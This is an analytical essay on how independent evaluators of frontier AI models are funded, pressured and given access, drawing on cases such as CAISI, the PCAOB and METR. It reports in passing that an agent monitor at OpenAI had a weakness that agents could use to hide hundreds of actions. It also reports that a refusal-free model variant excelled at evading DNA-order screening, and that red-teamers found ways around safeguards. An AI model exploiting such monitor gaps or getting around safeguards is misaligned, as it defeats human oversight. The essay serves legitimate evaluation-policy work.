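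The centre's instructions add to this pressure. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's duties assessing both American and "adversary" systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The second duty gives the centre a reason to keep quiet about faults in American models that a foreign regulator might use.

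Politicians have also used the findings. When CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the report was "clear that American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The results did favour the American models, the best of which solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. If there was a slant, it lay in the choice of which developers to test and what to put in the announcement.

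The choice of what to test can shift even under one president. The 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, and the administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this. Khanna mainly complains that the centre no longer publishes such findings, and he asks whether it will test for propaganda at all.

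Staff at the US centre for AI safety were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House, according to two former officials who asked not to be named. Their claim appears in an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, but the article gives no example of a changed result.

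Political pressure can also work without an order. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise that NIST ran with Humane Intelligence, and found 139 new ways around the safeguards. NIST never published the report. People familiar with it told WIRED that this was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former staff member said that releasing such work had been very difficult even under Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. If the account is right, a rule against political instructions would not have prevented this, because officials withheld the report out of fear of a government that had not yet taken office.

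### Would closeness to the White House help?

Some people argue that moving CAISI closer to the president would give it more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because it has had little influence in its current position. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how, in summer 2026, the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its evaluations apparently made little difference. The contest over these decisions was between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In July the White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of security flaws.

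The centre is short of money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and Transformer puts its 2026 total at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan spread over two years. A House bill would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that congressional budget rules allowed. An earlier draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million.

A levy would do more for an evaluator's funding than closeness to a president would. Even the low estimate for Koivula and Tlaie's fund, $47.5 million a year, is about three times CAISI's budget, and money that depends on the White House's favour can be lost with it. The case for closeness is stronger on influence, since a good evaluation is of little use if the people deciding on a release never read it. But a centre can brief the president's staff without letting them decide what it publishes. The arrangement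 the Associated Press describes is informal, so it is hard for outsiders to tell briefings from instructions.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a public evaluator can be close to ministers and still do respected work. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and taxpayers fund it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer found that developers' documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI.

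The British institute is also much better funded than the American centre and has more than three times the staff. The Associated Press puts the American centre's $10 million at about one eighth of the British budget, which implies some $80 million a year. Transformer's ratio of almost six to one, applied to $15 million, gives a similar figure of just under $90 million.

None of this money comes from a levy, so Britain has avoided the American trouble for other reasons. One is probably that both main parties have supported the institute. A Conservative government founded it in 2023, and the Labour government that took over in July 2024 kept it but changed its direction. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would concentrate on security risks, not bias or freedom of speech. An elected government openly decided what to test, which many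 people would call legitimate. It was still an example of the fourth channel, and a levy would not have prevented it.

The institute has no statute of its own to protect it and cannot compel developers to cooperate. A government that disliked its reports could reorganise it, much as the US government has reorganised its own institute. Its record shows that it can still do its work while it has political goodwill.

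### An overseer with its own levy

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, is the closest thing to a test of whether a levy protects evaluators from political pressure. Congress created it as a private non-profit in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It is funded by an annual fee on listed companies and brokers, and those that don't pay face legal action. Kalkar and colleagues take it as a model for funding AI evaluation. Its 2025 budget was about $400 million, more than 25 times CAISI's funding in 2026.

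The protection covers little beyond the board's funding. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. Congress originally allowed the SEC to remove members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. The Court assumed that the SEC's own commissioners had the same protection, and held that two layers of it left the president with too little control over the board. Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss members at will.

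The SEC has used its powers over the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) under successive administrations. It replaced the entire board at the end of 2017, during Trump's first year. In June 2021, under Biden, it removed the chair, William Duhnke, and announced that it would seek candidates for all five seats. Erica Williams, who took over in January 2022, left in July 2025 after the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, reportedly asked her to resign. In January 2026 the SEC named another chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members.

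These changes pushed in different directions. Before the 2021 removal, senators including Elizabeth Warren had complained that the board was too soft on audit firms, and under Williams its fines reached a record of about $35.7 million in 2024. After she left, the board postponed a new quality-control standard for audit firms by a year, and the SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9%, to $362 million, including steep cuts to board members' pay. In the model's terms, the manager's leaning, w, changed sign with elections.

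These events concern rules, fines and budgets, and they don't show that anybody altered inspection findings. Dismissals can also correct a board that has grown too friendly with the firms it oversees. Still, audit firms can expect the board's strictness to change with elections, so a firm facing a strict board may do best to wait for a more lenient one.

The levy spared the board from competing for money in Congress each year, but Congress could still abolish it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. A later law can undo such arrangements, as happened in Italy in 2019 to the advantage of large municipalities.

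An AI fund modelled on the PCAOB would probably share its strengths and weaknesses. It could pay its evaluators steadily through a change of government, which CAISI cannot promise to do. Its manager would remain exposed to political pressure unless the law also protected appointments, and the 2010 ruling limits how far Congress can do that for American bodies that exercise government power.

### Rankings that changed and statistics that did not

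The World Bank's *Doing Business* report is the first case here with a falsified result; the earlier cases show only pressure or the means to apply it. The report ranked about 190 countries each year by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments competed to move up the ranking.

In 2017, China was set to fall from 78th to 85th in the next edition of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase, for which it needed the support of China, one of its largest shareholders. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed the ranking team to improve China's position, as had Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and one of her advisers. Staff tried changing the method, for example by adding Hong Kong's figures to China's.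 In the end they altered the data on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes, and China stayed 78th.

WilmerHale also examined the 2020 edition, in which staff had raised Saudi Arabia's score. It linked the change partly to a wish to reward a country that bought advisory services from the Bank. Georgieva rejected the findings about her. The board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, found in October 2021 that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and she kept her post. The dispute is over who was responsible for the changes. The Bank had already published corrected figures that put China 85th, and it discontinued the report on the day it released WilmerHale's findings.

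Political pressure changed a published ranking by seven places, and nearly three years passed before the Bank admitted to irregularities in the data. A levy would not have protected the report, because nobody threatened its budget. The pressure came from the Bank's own leaders, who wanted something from a government the Bank was measuring.

AI evaluators have similar room for choice. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, included a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but on average it reached only step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. An official could truthfully lead with the success to alarm people or with the average to reassure them. The published assessment gives both figures, and it helps that two institutions under different governments had to agree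 on the text.

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. Large revisions are normal when employers answer the survey late. Career staff compile the figures, and the commissioner doesn't see them until they are final.

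The evidence since then suggests that the risk of political interference has risen, but not that the numbers have been altered. In September 2025 the bureau revised June again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs, the first monthly fall since 2020. This was unwelcome news for the president, who had just dismissed the bureau's head. Days later the bureau estimated that the economy had created 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than first reported. This estimate is weaker evidence of independence, since most of that year fell under Biden and the White House readily quoted it.

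The risk is that McEntarfer's successors will shade their reports because they know one bad jobs report can get them fired. Trump's first choice to replace her, the economist E. J. Antoni, had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report, and the White House withdrew his nomination in September 2025. Unemployment claims, tax records and private payroll data would expose a crude falsehood about jobs, which keeps k, the penalty for shading, high. Outsiders can rarely check an evaluation of an unreleased AI model in that way, so a similar dismissal at an AI fund could do more harm.

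### When developers lobby the government

Political and commercial pressure, treated so far as alternatives, can overlap. Developers also lobby governments, so they may still indirectly influence a fund under political control.

The dispute over CAISI gives this reply some support. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models and hinder innovation. Transformer reports that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pressed for terms friendlier to industry. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a vetting scheme is not independent if the government and the companies design it together. She notes that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not an independent evaluator.

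But not all developers wanted a weaker evaluator. OpenAI supported CAISI in talks with officials and published a proposal to give it more resources and responsibilities. A cynical explanation is that OpenAI prefers a small civilian centre that it knows, and that cannot block a release, to security agencies that might block one. Whatever the motive, companies were lobbying over who should test them, a choice that a pooled fund is supposed to take away from them.

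A levy might even strengthen developers' claim to be heard. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their medicines since 1992, a precedent Kalkar and colleagues also cite. Congress must renew those fees every five years, and before each renewal the Food and Drug Administration negotiates with the industry over what it will do in return, including target times for reviews. The companies therefore influence how quickly reviewers must work, though they don't choose the reviewers. An AI levy that expired every few years would invite the same bargaining, while a permanent one would give developers fewer occasions for it.

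A publicly controlled fund has one advantage over direct payment: a developer that lobbies the government can be opposed by rival developers and other groups, while one that hires its own evaluator faces no such opposition. Sacks has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of being a "duopoly" bent on eliminating open-source competitors, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

Another danger is that a government may lean towards one developer and against another, as Anthropic's treatment in 2026 suggests. In the earlier formula, shading is (L + R × w)/k, where L is the developer's remaining hold and w is the manager's leaning. The example set L at 0.5, R at 1.5 and k at 10. If w is 0.5 for a company the government likes and −0.5 for one it dislikes, the first company's report is 0.125 too favourable and the second's is 0.025 too harsh. When each developer paid its own evaluator,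 both reports were 0.2 too favourable.

Both errors are smaller than before, but they now differ in size. Equal shading leaves two developers in the right order for a customer or regulator comparing them, whereas unequal shading can put the more dangerous model ahead of the safer one. Random assignment would not prevent this if every evaluator in the draw knew which company the government favoured. Rechecks by an institute in another country might, because a foreign government would seldom favour the same companies.

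## Whether developers that pay nothing cooperate less

An evaluator that resists pressure from its funder and its government can still write a poor report if the developer shares too little with it. Critics of pooled funds expect developers to cooperate less with an evaluator sent by a fund than with one they hired themselves. If so, a fund might reduce shading but also make reports less informative.

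Access has several parts, from early models to permission to publish, and a developer can be generous with one and stingy with another.

Early access is much more useful if it includes the right version of the model. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous biology requests, but the model itself still refused many steps in a protein-design test, which SecureBio said limited its analysis. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in June, OpenAI also supplied a variant without the trained refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, this variant set a record on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, while the version meant for release refused the task outright. With that version alone, SecureBio would not have learned what the model can do if somebody gets around the refusals.

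### What a fee might buy

A developer that pays for an evaluation has some reason to help with it. The contract lists what each side must provide, the manager who approved the fee will want something for it, and the developer may want to use the results. Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI, for example, has an obvious use for the company, since ITPro reports that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers.

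But whoever pays also helps write the contract. A developer can order five days of tests on one risk and nothing else, and an evaluator that wants the job is in a weak position to ask for more.

The fee is probably small compared with what else developers have at stake. AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take confidential information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A developer can vet an evaluator it picked itself, but might trust an assigned one less. So if developers cooperated less under a pooled fund, losing the choice of evaluator would be a more likely cause than the change in who pays. This complicates the case for a fund, because the evidence from Italy and Gujarat favours removing that choice.

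Developers also gain from evaluations they don't pay for. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the American government's testing centre early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer. The centre found two new security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. The full attack worked about half the time. Taxpayers funded the centre's work, and OpenAI learned of flaws it could then fix. OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the government.

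### Factories that got their audits free

The closest field evidence comes from the Gujarat experiment, in which half the factories received an assigned auditor paid by the researchers. Every factory still had to send an annual audit report to the pollution board. Among the factories that paid nothing, the submission rate was 70% in both 2009 and 2010. Among those that chose and paid their own auditors, it was 74% in 2009 and 64% in 2010. Duflo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in either year.

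The experiment had 233 factories in one group and 240 in the other, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The 2009 figures are compatible with anything from a fall in submission of about 12 percentage points under free audits to a rise of about 4, and the 2010 figures with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 14. The experiment is good evidence that cooperation did not collapse, but only weak evidence that it did not decline slightly.

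The audits were mandatory for both groups, which limits the lesson for AI. A factory that failed to submit a report could in theory lose its water and electricity or have to close, but the board often left non-submission unpunished. Factories that didn't submit usually claimed that the rules did not cover them. Refusing therefore carried fairly little risk, yet the factories with assigned auditors did not refuse more often than the others. This makes the result a little more informative than it would have been under strict enforcement.

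The free audits also saved a factory the usual fee but gave it a stricter auditor in place of one who would probably have reported what it wanted. The saving might have encouraged factories to submit and the stricter auditor might have discouraged them, but the submission rates don't show how large each effect was.

Pollution audits also require much less help from the company. An auditor visited three times a year for about a day, an air sample took 30 to 45 minutes, and the factory had to do little more than let the auditor in. An AI evaluator may need engineers to explain a system that nobody outside the company has seen, and a developer can withhold that help without openly refusing.

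### AEF-1 and the days evaluators get

The main yardstick for cooperation with AI evaluators is AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, issued in 2025. Under the standard, as summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator must at least be free to put any question to the model, and ideally can also see its internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to run tests more than once, enough time, and control over its methods and how it presents the results. Evaluators that adopt AEF-1 complete a checklist on these conditions and on conflicts of interest. AEF-1 allows developers to pay evaluators but not to control their organisation or finances.

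AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio reported in a published disclosure that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit but got only four days, according to NPR. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. If those are calendar days, that is at most ten business days, half the 20 that AEF-1 says are often needed.

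In a made-up example, a model has a hidden fault, and an evaluator has a 10% chance of finding it on each working day. The evaluator's chance of finding it is 34% after four days, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. An evaluator paid by the developer and given ten days would have to hide 47% of its findings before the public learned as little from it as from a candid evaluator given four days. A pooled fund could therefore do harm if it took away most of evaluators' testing time, but losing a day or two would matter much less than evaluators hiding many of their findings.

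It is hard to tell whether payment affects how many days of access an evaluator gets. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts nothing from others. It never ties funding to results, and its policy is to state in every public report whether it received any. Its posts on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol describe its access in some detail but do not give payment terms. Its access to GPT-5.5 ran from 2 to 9 April, which is six weekdays.

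Comparing SecureBio's paid and unpaid evaluations could be a fairer test than comparing different evaluators, because the same staff do both kinds. Researchers could compare the testing days, model versions and redactions in each kind, but they would probably need more cases than SecureBio has had. If testing periods vary with a standard deviation of five working days, detecting a five-day difference with 80% probability takes about 16 evaluations of each kind. Even with enough cases, the comparison could be biased if SecureBio asks for money mainly from the companies that demand the most work.

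AEF-1 does little for an evaluator that a developer turns away. Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to assess something. Bak-Coleman (2026) adds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it cannot address the use of future access to influence current evaluations. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

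An evaluator funded from elsewhere can still depend on a developer for models and computing power. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and asked who designed each one and who controlled the models, computing power and funding. Projects whose evaluators controlled the design but not these resources were at most partly independent. The researchers counted philanthropic grants as resources the evaluator controlled, but counted free computing from a developer only in part, because the developer could withdraw it. A pooled fund could pay for computing to replace it.

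### Terms for evaluators inside the companies

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter from researchers, asks that evaluators get the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff and direct contact with the board. Companies could redact reports only temporarily, and only to protect things such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The letter also asks for funding arrangements that let evaluators keep their income after an unflattering report, which a pooled fund could provide.

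Anthropic offers the most direct comparison between paid and unpaid evaluators, since it pays Accenture but not METR. In October, CNBC reported that METR and other non-profits were in talks with Anthropic about trying out parts of Accenture's arrangement at their own expense. Reuters has since reported that Anthropic granted METR employee-level access, which it had also promised Accenture. On paper, at least, METR got the same level of access as Accenture while refusing payment.

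Anthropic gave METR a good deal of information for its study of the company's research pace, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, but restricted what could be published. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. That may well be true, but the same concern would apply if Anthropic had paid for the study.

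Access at OpenAI has varied a lot, even for evaluators that charge nothing. METR's team first had two days on site for the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and two more invitations brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose summaries were often wrong or missed important details.

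In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

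OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research is better on this point. It gives a team of six four months inside the company. The blogger thezvi quotes its main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

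Those terms still leave OpenAI a good deal of control. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it selects the employees Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance, and OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones. thezvi concludes that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September.

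| Evaluation | Who paid the evaluator | Time allowed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Part of a five-year programme | No agreed standard for access or reporting when it began |
| METR at Anthropic, research pace | METR's donors | About 11 weeks | Heavy redaction |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring | METR's donors, for METR's share | 3 weeks | Under escort; public summary only |
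| METR's team at OpenAI, Hugging Face incident | METR took no payment from OpenAI | 6 days on site | Much of the analysis left to AI agents |
| SecureBio at OpenAI, Astra | SecureBio seeks costs from some developers, nothing from others | 4 business days | Narrower scope than planned |

These cases do not support the claim that evaluators need payment from a developer to get deep access. Evaluators that charged nothing got between six days and eleven weeks of access, a much wider range than any visible difference between paid and unpaid work. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. But the table has only one clearly paid case, which Anthropic announced in September, so most of that case's results are still to come.

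The cases are also a skewed sample. Developers gain credibility from inviting an evaluator as well known as METR, and OpenAI let evaluators in after a public scandal and under the White House accord. The developer had agreed to the evaluation in every case, whereas a pooled fund with compulsory assignment would also send evaluators to companies that never wanted one. Those companies are the most likely to delay cooperating.

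### Dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about whether employees can do so safely. The company dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson described as violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

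OpenAI disputed that account, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing contracts with them, according to CNBC. Both accounts may be partly true, because an employee who tells an evaluator something without approval could be breaking a company policy on sensitive information. Nobody outside OpenAI has published enough evidence to show which account is right.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have discouraged other employees from speaking to evaluators. Paying evaluators from a fund would not help an employee who fears being fired. Koivula and Tlaie's safeguards against retaliation cover the assessors, so a developer's own staff would need separate legal protection.

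### The fee that bought no access to China

A common reply to the objection is that cooperation depends on legal duty, not on who pays. The history of the PCAOB, the levy-funded inspector of audit firms, supports this. Since 2002, American law has required foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States to accept PCAOB inspections. But Chinese authorities, citing sovereignty and state secrets, refused to let the board inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong firms' audits of Chinese clients. More than 200 Chinese companies sold shares in the United States during these years, and the larger ones paid the board's annual fee.

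In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required American regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if the board had been unable to inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In August 2022 the board signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities, and its inspectors began work in Hong Kong the next month. That December it announced that it had complete access for the first time. In its first reports, in May 2023, it described serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined.

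The fee had been in place all along, so the change very probably came from the threat of delisting. Still, the obstacle was a foreign government rather than a reluctant company, and the board had a penalty that Chinese companies badly wanted to avoid. An AI fund would need something comparable, such as the power to delay a release until the evaluators have finished. Gujarat shows how little a duty achieves without enforcement. Factories there officially faced closure if they didn't submit a report, but around three in ten still submitted none, whoever was paying the auditor.

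Law also secures some kinds of cooperation better than others. A statute can specify 20 business days, a version of the model without refusals and a deadline for publication, but it can hardly require an engineer to mention an odd result that nobody asked about. If payment buys anything, it is probably this kind of goodwill, which neither the Gujarat figures nor the published access terms can measure.

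### What developers must do now

Few developers have any legal duty to admit an outside evaluator. In the United States, the White House accord and the federal testing centre's agreements are voluntary, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the Illinois audits begin only in 2028. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, treats outside assessment as a matter of judgment, describing how its member companies arrange it "where appropriate".

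Other countries mostly let developers assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering both. The independent checks come more often from financial supervision and data protection, where regulators already had inspection powers, than from laws written for AI.

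The European Union goes furthest. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but they may do this themselves. Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, carry out its own evaluations (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024). The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse, with a maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 92 applies only when other information falls short or a serious risk appears, so evaluators don't get a routine right of access before each release.

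The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, fills part of that gap. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they search properly and find nobody suitable. After release, they must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against those who test and publish responsibly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta declined.

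Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluator. The AI Office held a workshop on how to judge whether evaluators are qualified and independent, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results. A pooled fund could use such criteria to draw up its own list of evaluators. If the Commission then appointed evaluators from that list as its experts under Article 92, they would have a legal right of access that no donor or industry body can give them.

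## Influences that a change of payer leaves in place

An evaluator with a legal right of entry and a fee from a fund could still have reasons to go easy on a developer. Its staff may hope for jobs there, own shares in it or work in the same office as its employees. METR already refuses developers' money and has been unusually frank about the influences that remain.

### The next invitation

In August 2026, METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR says in a footnote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its main conclusions.

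The investigators wrote some things differently because of how developers might react, which is shading as defined here. The effect was probably small, and METR's motive was public-spirited, since it wanted outside investigations to continue. But a levy would not remove that motive as long as developers could still refuse those investigations.

A fund could more easily replace the free computing. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in this investigation, roughly 3% of the donations it received in 2024. Even the low estimate for Koivula and Tlaie's fund, $47.5 million a year, would cover that more than a hundred times. But no fund can buy an unreleased model, because only its developer can supply it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three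 covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

Access also comes with conditions on speech. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post in which METR (2026) reported its June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. In its confidentiality policy, METR (2026) tells staff to base comments about AI companies on public information, and to avoid saying, for example, that no company is close to a certain ability, except in official statements. Companies would be unlikely to share secrets without such rules, but the rules also keep evaluators out of public debates in which they know more than almost anyone else.

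Even so, METR has criticised a company that had the power to veto its review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called this evidence inadequate. The lowest probability that employees could choose on the most important question was "<50%", and Anthropic had followed up with the five whose first answers suggested more risk. Anthropic let METR publish the review without redactions.

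The review is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on access and still find fault. It is weaker evidence that an evaluator would do so when the problems are most serious, because METR, based on its own tests and other outside evidence, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. A review that called the model dangerous would have been a harder test of the veto.

Anthropic has since loosened its terms. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools, and METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can still end the arrangement. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

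### Friends and former colleagues

Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". When METR wrote this, it was working from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff. METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, an article on the Argentine news site El Destape. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

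Nobody has measured whether these friendships affect METR's findings. The experiments on unconscious bias give some reason to expect an effect, since people favoured clients they had never met. In Italy, public finances improved most where the new auditor lived far from the municipality.

Embedding evaluators inside a company gives them better information and more chances to make friends there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent. The precedent is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its bank supervision. Staff told him that colleagues had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. Those banks did not choose their supervisors and could not refuse to let them in, so fear of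 losing fees or access cannot explain the deference.

### A job at the company next

An evaluator's employees may be able to earn more by joining a developer. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's rating of the future employer with other agencies' ratings of the same company, before and after the period leading up to the move. If the company's finances had improved, the other agencies should have raised their ratings too.

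Before they changed jobs, the departing analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of other companies, so general leniency doesn't explain the pattern. Their ratings of the future employer also became less informative when compared with the market's view of its credit. An analyst might sincerely come to admire a company and then want to work there, which would produce much the same pattern without any bargain and still give the public a rating that was too high.

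The prospect of a new job can also make people more careful. In *The Job Rating Game*, Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found that Moody's analysts who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues rating similar securities at the same time. Banks presumably wanted skilled analysts, and accurate ratings showed that skill. AI developers also have reason to hire people who are good at finding faults in models. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may therefore test its model thoroughly but still soften the report.

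A levy does not protect a fund's own staff from such job offers. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an official from the PCAOB, the levy-funded body that inspects audit firms. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections, and the official brought confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to examine. A second PCAOB employee moved to KPMG that summer. A third, who was still at the board and hoped for a job at KPMG, gave the firm later lists. KPMG staff went back over the paperwork for audits on a list before the inspectors arrived.

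A KPMG partner reported the leak in early 2017, and the firm dismissed several people. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training tests. Knowing which audits would be inspected let staff tidy them up beforehand, without having to persuade an inspector to soften a finding.

The leak matters for pooled funds because rechecks work best when the assessed party cannot prepare for them. In Gujarat, the people who repeated the measurements arrived unannounced. An AI fund would need to keep its test questions secret, since a developer that obtained them could train its model on the answers. A fund employee who wanted a job at a developer could offer it the questions.

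### Shares, gifts and other business

Shares are the simplest of these ties to remove, because an evaluator can make its staff sell them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bans such holdings and also rules out operational dependence, which is hard to avoid for a team that needs Anthropic's hardware, offices and internal tools. Scripps News reported in November that Anthropic planned to go public that month. Once a developer is listed, evaluators may own a little of it through a pension or an index fund. American audit rules ban direct holdings in a client but allow small indirect ones, and a pooled fund for evaluators could do the same.

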